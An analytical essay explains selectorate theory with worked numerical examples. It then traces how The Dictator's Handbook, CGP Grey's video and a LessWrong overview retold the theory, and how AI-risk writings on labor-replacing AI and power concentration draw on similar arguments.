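# Selectorate theory in AI-risk writing: what was borrowed and what was misread

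## Selectorate theory as its authors set it out

Selectorate theory, from political science, holds that how rulers treat the people they govern depends on how many supporters they need to stay in office. Writers on AI risk have taken it up because it seems able to predict whether a ruler who needs no workers or soldiers, because machines have replaced them, would neglect everyone else.

Four political scientists, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, developed the theory in a series of articles and then in the book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Popular retellings came later. The original theory uses game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when each one's result depends on what the others do. A leader who depends on a handful of people can keep their support with money and favors. If she depends on thousands, the money spreads too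 thin, and she does better to spend it on things that benefit everyone at once, such as courts, roads or defense. Whether that logic applies to a ruler with machines depends on details of the model that short summaries usually leave out.

### Who is in the model

Every country in the model has a leader and a challenger who wants the job. The authors call the leader "she" and the challenger "he". Each country also has three groups of people, one inside another.

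A country has N residents, of whom S belong to the selectorate, the people with some say in choosing the leader. The book describes them as having the "qualities or characteristics institutionally required to choose the government's leadership", and adds that the same qualities are necessary for receiving private benefits from the leadership. Depending on the country, the quality might be adult citizenship, a party card, a military rank or noble birth. Residents without it are the disenfranchised.

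The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The book defines it as a group large enough that its support gives the leader power over the rest of the selectorate and over the disenfranchised. The definition doesn't mention votes. In a military regime, people with guns are in the coalition because the leader needs their support to stay in power.

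The University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides on the theory, gives some typical cases. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens, and the winning coalition (W) is a majority or plurality of voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate is the party members, and the coalition is the central committee. A junta's selectorate is drawn from the officers, and its coalition is some critical group of colonels. A monarchy's selectorate is drawn from the nobles and clergy, and its coalition is some critical group of barons. Even in a democracy, W can be smaller than a majority of voters. In a two-party parliamentary system with single-member districts, a prime minister needs the support of half the legislators, and each of them needs half the voters in a district, so W is about a quarter of the voters.

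Being in the selectorate matters because it gives a person a chance of joining the winning coalition. The book puts that chance at anywhere from just above zero to around 50 percent, with the highest chance in democracies.

The leader wants above all to keep her job, and then to have as much money as possible left over to spend as she likes. She keeps the job by providing two sorts of benefit. Public goods reach everyone in the country and include property rights, the rule of law and national security. Private goods go only to members of the winning coalition and include state-granted monopolies, kickbacks and access to shops that stock foreign goods.

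Real policies mix public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, borrow an example from the political scientist Robert Bates. Many African governments made farmers sell their crops to a state board at less than the world price, then kept production going with cheap loans, fertilizer and seed. A fair price would have helped every farmer, but the subsidies went only to farmers the government chose. The theory is meant to explain the balance between the two kinds of spending, not the presence of either.

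### One round of the game

The 2002 article gives the leader a fixed sum of revenue, R, which arrives every round. Fuller versions add taxes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write the budget constraint like this:

pg + Wz ≤ R + N·r·φ(g)

The left side is spending. The leader buys g units of public goods at price p and gives each of W supporters z in private goods. The right side is revenue. R is now income that doesn't depend on the residents' efforts, such as oil money or foreign aid. The rest is tax, collected at rate r from N residents who each produce φ(g). Output per resident rises with public goods because people get more done when they are healthy, informed and able to move around.

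W multiplies z on the left side, so it works as the price of private goods. To give every supporter one more unit, a leader with ten supporters pays 10 and a leader with a million pays a million. The price p of public goods doesn't change with W. Most of the theory's conclusions about spending come from this difference.

A round then runs as follows.

1. The leader chooses her coalition and announces how much she will provide in public and private goods.
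2. The challenger, having seen this, chooses a coalition of his own, which includes at least one of the leader's supporters, and announces a rival offer.
3. Every member of the selectorate picks one of the two.
4. The winner carries out the announced offer. The loser leaves the game for good, and the next round brings a new challenger.

The leader falls only if fewer than W members of her own coalition stay with her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him. Since she has no reason to reward more supporters than she needs, her coalition ordinarily has exactly W members, so a single defection can bring her down if at least W members of the challenger's coalition back him. The opinions of people outside both coalitions don't affect the result.

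In the theory, each member of the selectorate also has some personal liking for each politician, which the authors call affinity and which could stand for friendship or shared ideas. Everyone knows the members' affinities for the leader, but nobody knows their affinities for the challenger until he takes office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the W people closest to him, who may not include those who put him there. Affinities are always too small to outweigh material rewards, but they matter a lot in the model because they make a defector's future uncertain.

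### The arithmetic of few and many supporters

In the simplest case in the article by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can offer each of them $100 instead, and they prefer the cash. If she needs 100 supporters, she can offer each of them only $10, and they prefer the public good.

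That choice is all or nothing, but the toy example below allows a mixture. Its functions are illustrative and not the authors' own. A supporter's payoff is z + ln g, where z is her private goods and g is public goods. The logarithm makes the first few units of public goods very valuable and each further unit a little less so. Revenue is 1,000 and a unit of public goods costs 1.

Suppose a politician wants to make the best offer this money allows. Spending 1 more on public goods adds 1/g to each supporter's payoff, while handing it out as cash adds only 1/W, because W people share it. The best mixture makes these two gains equal, so g = W.

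With W = 10, the best offer is 10 units of public goods and 99 in cash for each supporter. With W = 500, it is 500 units of public goods and 1 in cash for each supporter. Everyone outside the coalition gets only the public goods, so an outsider's payoff is ln 10, about 2.3, in the first country and ln 500, about 6.2, in the second. A supporter's payoff changes far more, from about 101 in the first country, more than forty times an outsider's, to about 7.2 in the second, one unit more than an outsider's.

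Revenue in this example is a fixed sum that doesn't depend on anyone's labor, so both rulers can already do without taxpayers. The one who needs 500 supporters still spends half the budget on public goods.

### The loyalty norm and what the leader keeps

Both offers above use up the whole budget, so if the leader had to match them in full, she would have nothing left for herself. She can pay less because she can make a promise that the challenger can't.

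Her supporters know that she wants to keep them, so they can count on continuing to receive private goods. The challenger can offer a large payment for helping him take office, but he can't credibly promise a lasting place, since neither he nor the defector knows yet who his favorites will be. Every ranking of favorites is equally likely, so a defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S. The authors use this ratio to measure what they call the loyalty norm. The lower the ratio, the more a supporter risks by leaving, and the more loyal supporters are.

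In the toy example, let S = 1,000. The chance is 1 percent when W = 10 and 50 percent when W = 500. To convert this chance into money, suppose that a payoff next round counts half as much as the same payoff today, a payoff in the round after that a quarter as much, and so on. All the later rounds together then count as much as the present one.

The leader with ten supporters pays each of them z now and z later, so a supporter who stays gets 2z. One who defects gets 99 from the challenger now and a 1 percent chance of z later. (Public goods are the same under both politicians here, so they cancel.) The leader is safe once 2z reaches 99 + 0.01z, which happens when z is about 49.75. She then pays her supporters about 497 in total, spends 10 on public goods and keeps 493.

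For the leader with 500 supporters, the condition is 2z = 1 + 0.5z, so z is two-thirds. She spends 333 on cash and 500 on public goods, and keeps 167. The table also includes a third country, with ten essential supporters drawn from a selectorate of only twenty, something like a small royal court.

| W | S | Chance of a lasting place | Public goods | Cash per supporter | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
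| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 49.75 | 493 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 66 | 330 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 0.67 | 167 |

The two countries with ten supporters differ only in how many replacements are available, and that alone moves 163 units from the supporters to the leader. The court and the 500-supporter country have the same loyalty norm, yet the leader of the larger coalition keeps half as much. Her advantage lies in promising future private goods, and she has few of those to promise. (In this example the loyalty norm affects only the cash. With the more general functions that the authors use, it lets a leader cut back on public goods as well.)

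The money left over is the leader's surplus, and it grows when supporters are more patient. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found this surprising and remark that, if the theory is right, "patience is not a virtue". People who care more about the future fear exclusion more, so they accept less money for their loyalty. If the next round counted for 90 percent of the present one rather than half, the leader with ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 would keep about 890 of her 1,000.

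The surplus also depends on the leader's current supporters being certain of their places, which they are not in many dictatorships, as under Stalin and Mao. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, reworked the 2008 model to see what happens when supporters are as unsure of their places under the incumbent as under the challenger. With a coalition of 300 in a selectorate of 10,000, a leader whose supporters feel secure keeps about a fifth of total revenue. When they feel equally insecure under both politicians, she keeps nothing, because she has lost the advantage that let her pay them less than her rival would. Public goods rise from about 352 units to 602, and private goods from about 43 per supporter to 52. Zeilberger treats the two cases as extremes, with most real autocracies between them, which seems right, since even an erratic ruler is better known than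 a newcomer. In the toy example, if the leader's ten supporters expected only an even chance of keeping their places in each later round, she would have to pay them about 66 each and would keep about 326, down from 493.

The exact form of the game greatly affects how bleak the result looks. The University of Chicago slides reduce it to a single round, in which a defector faces the W/S gamble immediately, with no sure payment beforehand. A politician either provides or doesn't provide a single public good, which costs p and is worth 1 to every citizen. The slides work backward from the selectorate's choice to show that the challenger would offer this good whenever p is less than S. The leader, whose supporters are sure of their private goods, provides it only when p is less than W. When p is between W and S, she therefore survives despite withholding a good that her rival would have promised.

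To hold office, a leader must spend (W/S)(R − p) + W when W, the number of her supporters, is below p, the cost of the public good, and (W/S)(R − p) + p when W is above p. Here S is the size of the selectorate and R is revenue. If revenue is 1,000, the selectorate is 1,000 and the public good costs 300, a leader with ten supporters spends 17, all of it on them, and keeps 983. A leader with 500 supporters provides the public good, spends 650 in total and keeps 350. The public good is equally valuable to the country in both cases, and would be worth providing in any country of more than 300 people.

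The small-coalition ruler provides no public good in the Chicago version and 10 units in the toy example because the functions have different shapes. A logarithm makes the first units so valuable that the ruler always provides some, while a good that comes whole or not at all can be too expensive for a coalition of ten to want. Coalition size affects provision in the same direction in both versions, but neither can be used to predict how much a real ruler with a tiny coalition would provide.

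### What the authors conclude

For the general model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove that a larger winning coalition shifts spending toward public goods and raises the total the leader must spend to survive, which shrinks her surplus. People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they gain from both the shift and the higher total. If the selectorate grows while the coalition stays the same size, supporters become easier to replace, so the leader spends less and both supporters and outsiders are worse off.

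A leader with more revenue spends more, whatever the size of the coalition, because a challenger could also offer more and the leader has to keep up. When the coalition is small, much of the extra spending goes to private goods.

These results hold only when W is no more than about half of S. Above that point, the effects of W and S reverse because of the rule for removing a leader. If a challenger must assemble 700 people out of 1,000, the leader needs only 301 to keep him from reaching 700, and a larger W reduces the number she has to please. The authors think systems with W above half of S are rare, and speculate that this is because members of the selectorate resist them. The claim that a larger W is always better for the public is therefore too strong, though the theory implies it for most countries.

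The 2002 article describes an extension in which the leader sets the tax rate and citizens decide how hard to work. A leader with a small coalition sets the rate that raises the most revenue. The tax hurts her supporters too, but she has plenty of money to compensate them, or she can exempt them. When W includes most of the population, the supporters are also the taxpayers, and taxing them heavily and then repaying them leaves them worse off because everyone works less. The leader therefore sets a lower rate, and the government provides only the public goods that are worth more than the private income people give up for them.

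The best-known prediction, that leaders with small coalitions last longer, is not strictly part of the model. In equilibrium the incumbent always matches the challenger's best offer, so she never loses office, whatever the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S). The authors acknowledge that they are speculating when they link surplus to survival. Their argument, which is reasonable but goes beyond the mathematics, is that a leader with a large reserve can buy off her supporters in a crisis, while a leader who has to spend nearly everything can't.

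The records of actual leaders fit the theory fairly well. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that democratic leaders stay in office about half as long as autocrats on average. They also explain why an autocrat's first years are more dangerous than later ones. In the model, a new leader discovers her favorites all at once, but in reality this takes years. Until she has finished sorting her supporters, they are unsure of their places and have less reason to be loyal. Autocrats who get through this period often stay in power until old age or illness removes them.

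In the Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), a discussion at Harvard, Bueno de Mesquita described newer work that builds this gradual learning into the model. The longer a leader stays in office, the surer the surviving members of her coalition become of their places, and the less she needs to spend to keep them. She also spends less on public goods, and a larger share of her spending goes to private goods. So two rulers with the same W and S can treat their populations differently because one has been in power for twenty years.

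The theory defines democracy and autocracy by the sizes of W and S. A democracy has a large W that is also a large fraction of S. An autocracy has a small W and a large S, often with elections that change nothing even though nearly everyone can vote. In a monarchy, both are small. The 2002 article claims that its measures of W and S track outcomes such as growth and civil liberties better than a plain measure of democracy does. Clarke and Stone (2008) dispute this on statistical grounds in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*.

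### What the model leaves out

*The Logic of Political Survival* sacrifices "detail and precision" to explain many political systems with two numbers. Some of these sacrifices matter more than others for a forecast about rulers with new technology.

Politicians in the basic model are equally skilled and get the same public goods from the same money, so a challenger can't win by being better at the job. In reality, an able leader could satisfy her coalition with less money and keep more for herself, and a leader with a new technology her rivals lacked would have the same kind of advantage. In the standard game, the challenger bids with the full resources of the state, and the leader must match that bid, which limits how much she can keep.

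The model also leaves out checks and balances, so no court can strike down the leader's budget and no legislature can delay it. Once she has W supporters, she does what she announced. A constitution matters only through its effect on how many supporters she needs and who may become one. This is a serious simplification for countries where judges and officials can refuse an order even though they have no say in who governs.

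Ideology also plays little role in the theory. Affinity could include shared beliefs, but the authors set it close to zero, so nobody accepts a worse offer for the sake of a cause. The leader has no program of her own and wants only to stay in power and have money to spend as she chooses. The theory doesn't cover how she spends it. Bueno de Mesquita said in the Growth Lab discussion that it might go to civic-minded projects or to a Swiss bank account. A ruler with a large surplus may therefore still share some of it with the public, though the theory predicts that she won't have to in order to stay in power.

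All members of the selectorate count equally, and all members of the coalition get the same private goods. A general with a tank division and a clerk in the same ministry would each add one to W. If one person's support brings along a thousand followers, the leader needs to reward only that person, so the real W may be much smaller than the number of supporters. W is even harder to count in countries without working rules for replacing a leader. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on applying the theory to autocracies, questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are useful concepts there.

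In the basic game, W and S are given and the institutions stay the same every round, so the leader only chooses how to spend within them. The 2008 article allows for revolution and for changes in the institutions, but the results about public goods, surplus and loyalty all compare one fixed W with another. They describe how a ruler who needs ten people behaves differently from one who needs five hundred, but not how a ruler who needs five hundred could come to need only ten, or what the other 490 would do during the change.

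## How the theory reached a general audience

Outside political science, selectorate theory has circulated mostly as advice. The model compares a leader who needs ten supporters with one who needs five hundred, and popular versions often turn this comparison into an instruction to depend on fewer people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) wrote *The Dictator's Handbook* for general readers. CGP Grey, who makes explanatory animations for YouTube, adapted it in October 2016 as *The Rules for Rulers*. In October 2021, Yoav Ravid posted a long overview of the theory on LessWrong, a forum where many people who write about AI risk publish.

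### *The Dictator's Handbook*

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith present the book as a more accessible version of the "thick, dense, technical tome" they had written with Siverson and Morrow. They left out the equations and kept most of the argument, including why a leader with many supporters turns to public goods.

The biggest conceptual change is the division of the selectorate into two groups. The nominal selectorate, or "interchangeables", is everyone with some legal say in choosing the leader, even if that say is a formality. The real selectorate, or "influentials", is the people who actually choose. The winning coalition becomes the "essentials". In the Soviet Union, every adult citizen could vote and so was an interchangeable. The voting members of the Communist Party were the influentials, and the essentials were a small group inside the party who picked the candidates and controlled policy.

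This is easier to picture than a single selectorate, but it leaves open which group to use as S in the ratio W/S. The book's figures for Bell, a small city in California, show the problem. In 2009 Bell had 9,395 registered voters, of whom 2,285 voted, and 473 votes would have been enough to win a seat on the city council. W/S is therefore about 5 percent if S is the registered voters and about 21 percent if S is the people who voted. In the toy example above, with ten supporters and a budget of 1,000, the leader would keep about 482 in the first case and 437 in the second.

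Bell is also the book's opening story, and it shows how Bueno de Mesquita and Smith typically persuade readers. Robert Rizzo became city manager in 1993 on $72,000 a year. By 2010, when he had to step down, he was earning $787,000 in a town where more than a quarter of people lived below the poverty line. Four of the five council members made close to $100,000 each, while comparable cities paid theirs an average of $4,800. In 2005, a special election in which fewer than 400 people voted had made Bell a "charter city", which freed it from a new state limit on council pay. Property tax in Bell was about 50 percent higher than in nearby communities.

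Bueno de Mesquita and Smith read this as the normal behavior of politicians who depend on very few people. That reading fits Rizzo well, since he needed the council's support and its members grew rich. It fits the council members less well. In the theory, the winning coalition gets the private goods, but nothing in the story suggests that the few hundred voters who could decide a council seat got anything except the same high taxes as their neighbors. The officials also disguised their pay by taking most of it as fees for sitting on city boards. In the model, a ruler can't survive by hiding what she takes, because everyone sees her offer before choosing. Secrecy may therefore explain what happened in Bell as much as coalition size does.

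The book's account of Louis XIV is closer to the theory and illustrates the loyalty norm, though without the ratio. When Louis took control of the French government in 1661, the state was nearly bankrupt, and the old aristocrats had already rebelled once. He opened the officer ranks and the bureaucracy to newcomers, including some commoners, and made the old nobles spend much of their time at Versailles, where their income depended on his favor. In the model's terms, he raised S, which made each supporter easier to replace and gave each one more to lose by being disloyal.

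The book then boils the theory down to five rules for anyone who wants to stay in power:

1. Keep the winning coalition as small as possible.
2. Keep the nominal selectorate as large as possible.
3. Control the flow of revenue.
4. Pay key supporters just enough to keep them loyal.
5. Don't take money from supporters to make other people's lives better.

The words "just enough" in the fourth rule matter because they leave the leader a surplus. Such details are easily lost. For example, a review on the economics blog Angry Bear shortened the rule to "Reward your essentials at all costs", which would leave the leader with no surplus.

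The first two rules have leaders change W and S, which are fixed in the basic game. The advice to shrink the coalition follows naturally from the claim that leaders with small coalitions keep more, but a leader who wants a smaller coalition may not be able to get one. The authors also became more confident about how long rulers last. In the 2002 article, they admitted they were speculating when they linked a large surplus to a long time in office. In the book, one of the lessons they draw from Bell is that depending on few people best assures political survival.

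Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also apply the same three groups to companies, charities and families, and suggest that readers look for the essential supporters behind their own chief executive. They left the statistical tests mostly to the academic work. Scholars who reviewed the book complained about loose definitions, among other things.

### Grey's video

In *The Rules for Rulers* (2016), an episode of *Cortex*, his podcast with Myke Hurley, Grey described how he made the video. He had been working on a script about what was wrong with the US government when he read *The Dictator's Handbook*, which pulled together ideas he already had. The American material shrank with each draft until only one paragraph was left, on how politicians can redraw districts or change the voting system so that they need fewer voters. Early drafts of the new script ran to 15,000 words. The final script has about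 3,000, and the video lasts twenty minutes.

By the time they recorded the episode, at the end of October 2016, the video had passed two million views. That figure is a minimum for the total audience, since it covers only the first days of a video that has been online for a decade. The video also greatly increased sales of the book. Grey had noted the book's Amazon sales rank beforehand, at around 50,000th, and he saw it reach 19th. The publisher then wrote to tell him that it had sold every copy and was printing more. Many of the book's readers probably came to it through Grey and already knew his version of the theory.

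Grey speaks as a veteran teaching an apprentice dictator. His three rules are to get the key supporters on your side, to control the treasure, and to minimize the number of key supporters. The second covers most of the book's material on revenue and payment, and the third is the book's first rule. None of his rules corresponds to the book's advice to keep the selectorate large.

Grey left the selectorate out of his video on purpose. He explained on the podcast that a ruler can have a few supporters who are very easy to replace, or many who are hard to replace, and that the difference matters a lot. For example, a chief executive who can replace the board members can do as he likes, while one who can't is beholden to them. But whenever Grey tried the idea on other people, he could see he was losing them, and he decided it was "one idea too many". He therefore understood the loyalty norm but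 didn't explain it to his viewers.

Without it, the two countries with ten essential supporters in the toy example look the same, although the leader keeps 493 in one and 330 in the other. Grey also changes the role of the people outside the coalition. In the theory, the leader can pay her supporters less because the rest of the selectorate could replace them. In Grey's version, a country consists of the keys and everyone else, and he calls voters who don't vote "irrelevant" to gaining power. He kept a line about "the rays of any sun king" but left out what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had used the Sun King to explain.

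The blog Laughing Squid reprinted the passage in which Grey introduces his central term, "keys to power". No king can fight, gather taxes or police the country by himself, so he depends on people who do these jobs for him. These people are the keys, "the individuals needed to make the necessary things happen".

That definition is Grey's. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith define the essentials as the supporters "without whom the leader would be finished", and describe the Soviet ones as people with the power to overthrow their boss. They consider what happens if someone changes sides, whereas Grey considers what happens if someone stops working. Grey did draw on their book, where they stress from the start that no leader governs alone and give Louis's inner circle part of the credit for France's law code. But they use this to show that rulers need help, not to decide who is in the coalition.

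Grey doesn't stick to his definition either. Elsewhere in the script the keys are "key supporters", and the danger is a rival who can sway a critical mass of them. In his account of democracies, the keys are blocs of voters, such as homeowners or the elderly, who don't run anything for the ruler. The video therefore uses both meanings, and a viewer could easily miss the difference.

The functional meaning matters most in Grey's third rule. If a key becomes unnecessary, "his skills no longer required", the ruler must kick him out. A new leader in the academic model also drops some of the people who put her in office, but only to make room for others she is closer to, and she still needs W people. (Her coalition is expected to shrink somewhat once she has settled in, but not because of anyone's skills.) Grey's ruler drops people because their work has lost its value, and ends up needing fewer.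 Someone thinking about machines could easily apply the line about skills to a general whose army runs itself. The general's skills have lost their value, but he may still be able to bring down the ruler.

Grey also changed the explanation of why some rulers treat the public well. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account, a politician who needs millions of voters can't pay them one by one, so she provides public goods. Grey raises the same problem but solves it with blocs, since she can reward farmers or pensioners as a group. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith discuss bloc voting too, but Grey's solution means he needs another reason for roads and universities. He argues that they raise revenue, because educated, free citizens produce more, so a democratic ruler can take a smaller share from each of them and still have plenty to spend.

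The 2008 model includes a version of this, in which output per resident rises with public goods. That effect supplements the effect of coalition size in the model, but in Grey's script it is nearly the whole explanation, whether or not it is sufficient. The change also fits awkwardly with the first half of his video, which treats every coin spent on citizens as a coin unavailable for buying loyalty. A blogger who reprinted much of the script in a 2019 commentary objected to that half because some spending, such as opening a gold mine, brings in more money than it uses.

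Grey uses the productivity argument to warn that if a stable democracy becomes very poor, or if someone finds a resource that "dwarfs the productivity of the citizens", a small group has a better chance of seizing power and a coup becomes worth the risk.

Parts of this argument are older than the video. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain that an empty treasury endangers a ruler because she can no longer pay her essential supporters, a different mechanism from Grey's with a similar result. In their introduction, they also ask how countries rich in natural resources can have such poor populations, and the 2008 budget constraint already included income that doesn't depend on anyone's work. The claim that a resource find endangers an existing democracy appears to be Grey's own. In the academic theory, such a find is extra revenue for whoever governs. A leader with a small coalition can do more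 or less as she pleases with it, and a leader with a large one can use it to lower taxes. Members of a large coalition also have little to gain from making it smaller.

Grey has a point, since a bigger prize does make a gamble more attractive. But his argument is about what plotters stand to win, and it barely covers whose support they would need afterward.

### The LessWrong overview

Ravid went back to *The Logic of Political Survival* and summarized it in about 14,000 words. He restored nearly everything that Grey had cut, including the selectorate, the ratio W/S, affinity, the challenger's inability to make credible promises, and the rule for removing a leader. He mentions the book's distinction between interchangeables and influentials but doesn't use it, because he thinks it matters only for bloc voting and indirect elections. He also keeps the point, easily lost in a list of rules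 for rulers, that supporters have their own views about the size of the coalition. If it shrinks, members of a large coalition lose, but members of a very small one may gain, provided they aren't the ones thrown out.

His opening case is Leopold II, one of the academic authors' own examples. As king of the Belgians, Leopold presided over wider suffrage, a right to strike and limits on child labor. In the Congo, which he owned personally, he ran a regime of forced labor and mutilation that killed millions of people. The same man ruled both places at once, so his character can't explain the difference, which makes the case a much better comparison than Bell. It still doesn't isolate coalition size, because the Congolese were a conquered people with no place in any selectorate, and Leopold in Belgium was a constitutional monarch who shared the credit for those reforms with parliaments and ministers.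 The academic authors estimate that the Belgian selectorate was only 137,000 people out of nearly six million.

Ravid left out the mathematics and the statistical evidence. He had tried to rebuild the model in Python and got stuck, and he hoped to review the evidence in another post, which he still hadn't written a year later. He defended the omission by saying that "on some level, the ideas speak for themselves", and added that he would probably find the theory valuable even if nobody had tested it. He acknowledged that coalition size is very hard to estimate and that the concept barely seems to fit some countries, including his own, Israel. Still, his readers got an unusually full account of what the theory implies but very little help in deciding whether to believe it.

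Some readers tested the theory against evidence of their own. Ravid had listed the Soviet Union among autocracies that provide very few public goods. A commenter who had lived there replied that it had free healthcare, free higher education for anyone who passed the exams, and great public transport. When Ravid said he had been thinking of Stalin's time, the commenter answered that the healthcare and transport existed then too, and that schooling had expanded enough to make everyone literate. Another reader questioned his recommendation of presidential over parliamentary systems, which follows from the theory because a directly elected president usually needs more votes. The reader pointed out that parliamentary systems seem to do better across many countries and periods, and Ravid had no answer yet. Neither exchange refutes the theory, but both concern predictions that a reader of the overview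 would have thought safe.

He also drew some implications that he hadn't found in the book. A leader has to satisfy her supporters but not necessarily benefit them, so she can gain from keeping them badly informed. This explains Bell better than coalition size does. Another implication is that in democracies, where the leader is rarely the richest person, wealthy people can trade gifts for policy.

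Ravid mentions AI once, in a passage about long-term spending. Democratic leaders leave office sooner, so he expects their usual advantage in providing public goods to disappear for projects whose benefits arrive late. His examples are AI safety, carbon capture and pandemic preparedness. He doesn't discuss what would happen if rulers no longer needed workers.

| | *The Dictator's Handbook* | Grey's video | LessWrong overview |
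|---|---|---|---|
| Selectorate | Split into interchangeables and influentials | Left out | One group, as in the original |
| Winning coalition | Essentials, who could bring the leader down | Keys to power, who make necessary things happen; also called supporters | As in the original |
| Loyalty norm | Told as replaceability | Left out on purpose | Kept, with the ratio W/S |
| Why rulers provide public goods | A large coalition costs too much to pay privately | Productive citizens bring in more revenue | As in the book |
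| Resource wealth | A puzzle about rich land and poor people | Makes a coup more likely | Extra revenue for whoever governs |
| Main support | Anecdotes | The logic of the rules | Leopold II and the logic of the model |

The theory's authors had some contact with both later versions. In his credits, Grey describes the video as adapted from *The Dictator's Handbook* and thanks Bueno de Mesquita and Smith. Ravid wrote to Bueno de Mesquita with a question and mentioned his draft. Bueno de Mesquita replied within two hours and agreed to read it before publication. Ravid thanks him for reading it but doesn't report his opinion of it. We also can't tell from Grey's credits whether Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would accept his definition of a key.

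## Which AI-risk writings use the theory, and the argument they share

Ravid's 2021 overview barely touched on AI. By early 2025, several writers on AI risk were asking what happens to the public when a ruler no longer needs its work. Their answers sound much like Grey's video, but there is little sign that most of them got the argument from him or from *The Dictator's Handbook*.

These writings all start from some form of labor-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. They warn of disempowerment, in which most people lose any effective say over their government.

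### What each text owes the theory

The closest connection is in *The Intelligence Curse*. Luke Drago first published it as an essay in January 2025, naming a worry that Rudolf Laine had described in an essay a few weeks earlier. A longer version by Drago and Laine came out as a series that April. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse by their people than countries with more varied economies. A rentier state lives mainly on rents, which are income from controlling a scarce asset rather than from taxing people's work. Drago explains the curse by arguing that such a state gains nothing by educating its citizens, and a state that lived off AI would be in the same position.

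The series cites Bueno de Mesquita and Smith at second hand. Drago and Laine quote a passage in which two political scientists, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, compare explanations of how oil-rich governments treat their citizens. Eibl and Hertog list a 2009 work by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith among the formal models that predict neglect. A reader of the series therefore meets Bueno de Mesquita and Smith as experts on oil, and learns their prediction but not their reasoning about winning coalitions.

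The possibly borrowed vocabulary comes in a later chapter, where Drago and Laine write that the "keys to power" might run entirely through non-human factors of production, such as land, capital and control over AI. They don't credit the phrase, which is an ordinary one. They do know Grey's work, because both versions contain the sentence "Humans need not apply, and so humans will not get paid", and the series links it to *Humans Need Not Apply*, Grey's 2014 video about automation. This is weaker evidence that they also had *The Rules for Rulers* in mind. If they did, they changed what a key is, because Grey's keys are people, who can change sides or stop working. Land and data centers can't change sides, but the people who control them can, so a ruler who depended on data centers might still have keys, though different ones.

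The theory's own terms are harder to find. In a LessWrong discussion of gradual disempowerment, one commenter lists the selectorate beside taxpayers and contributors as people a system has some reason to care about. In this passing remark, the commenter distinguishes paying taxes from having a say in who rules, which the longer texts often don't do.

Other writers reason in much the same way but cite different sources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why states serve their citizens. It draws on research about rentier states and on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their people for taxes and soldiers. It cites neither Bueno de Mesquita nor Grey.

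*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, says that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power", a point the *Handbook* also makes. Anyone who studies coups might say the same, and the report's references suggest that the idea came from that field. They include books by Milan Svolik on authoritarian rule, Naunihal Singh on military coups and Erica De Bruin on preventing them, but nothing on selectorate theory.

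*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) relies on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explained the spread of the vote in Europe as a concession elites made to prevent unrest. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's guide to the problem for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, explains governments' incentives in a single paragraph that mentions neither selectorate theory nor its popular versions.

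Shorter pieces show how easily people arrive at this idea. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, writes that however many divisions someone commands, other people can "veto the political order by withdrawing their contribution to it". This is very close to Grey's definition of a key, but it also simply describes a general strike. A forum post, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, offers the historical hypothesis that industrial work gathered people in cities, where they could organize and strike, while states came to need their taxes and their willingness to fight. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel similarly treats modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

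The longer texts also draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Forethought lists Drago's essay in its references. Drago and Laine link to both *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the latter, commented on their drafts. Hadshar has also written for Forethought. But neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Carvalho cites Drago, and all three texts came out in January 2025, so the idea seems to have occurred to several people at about the same time.

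### The argument in five premises

Put together, the texts make an argument that runs like this:

1. Rulers serve people only as far as they need them.
2. They need them for revenue and to carry out orders.
3. AI can supply both.
4. So the number of people a ruler must satisfy falls.
5. So public goods and rights go.

The texts differ in which of these they assert and in how sure they are.

| Premise | Drago and Laine | Kulveit and colleagues | Forethought | Carvalho | Hadshar |
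|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Service depends on need | Stated flatly, then qualified | Need explains most of it | Not claimed | Yes, and sympathy would fade too | Need is one reason among others |
| 2. Revenue and orders | Taxes and profits; also votes and threats | Taxes, security forces, law | Soldiers, officials, workers | Labor; also fear of unrest | Taxes; also fear of revolt |
| 3. AI supplies both | It will | It could | It could, if loyal to the leader | It could, but the state may go short of money | It could |
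| 4. Fewer people to satisfy | Perhaps | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps only the ruler | A small elite | AI companies instead of citizens |
| 5. Public goods and rights go | States will have reason to cut them | Rights go, but services may improve | Rights go; little on public goods | Both go, in a worst case | Governments stop serving most people |

### Why rulers serve people

Drago and Laine state the first premise most bluntly: "Powerful actors don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart." They argue that these actors care because you bring in money and can affect whether they stay in power.

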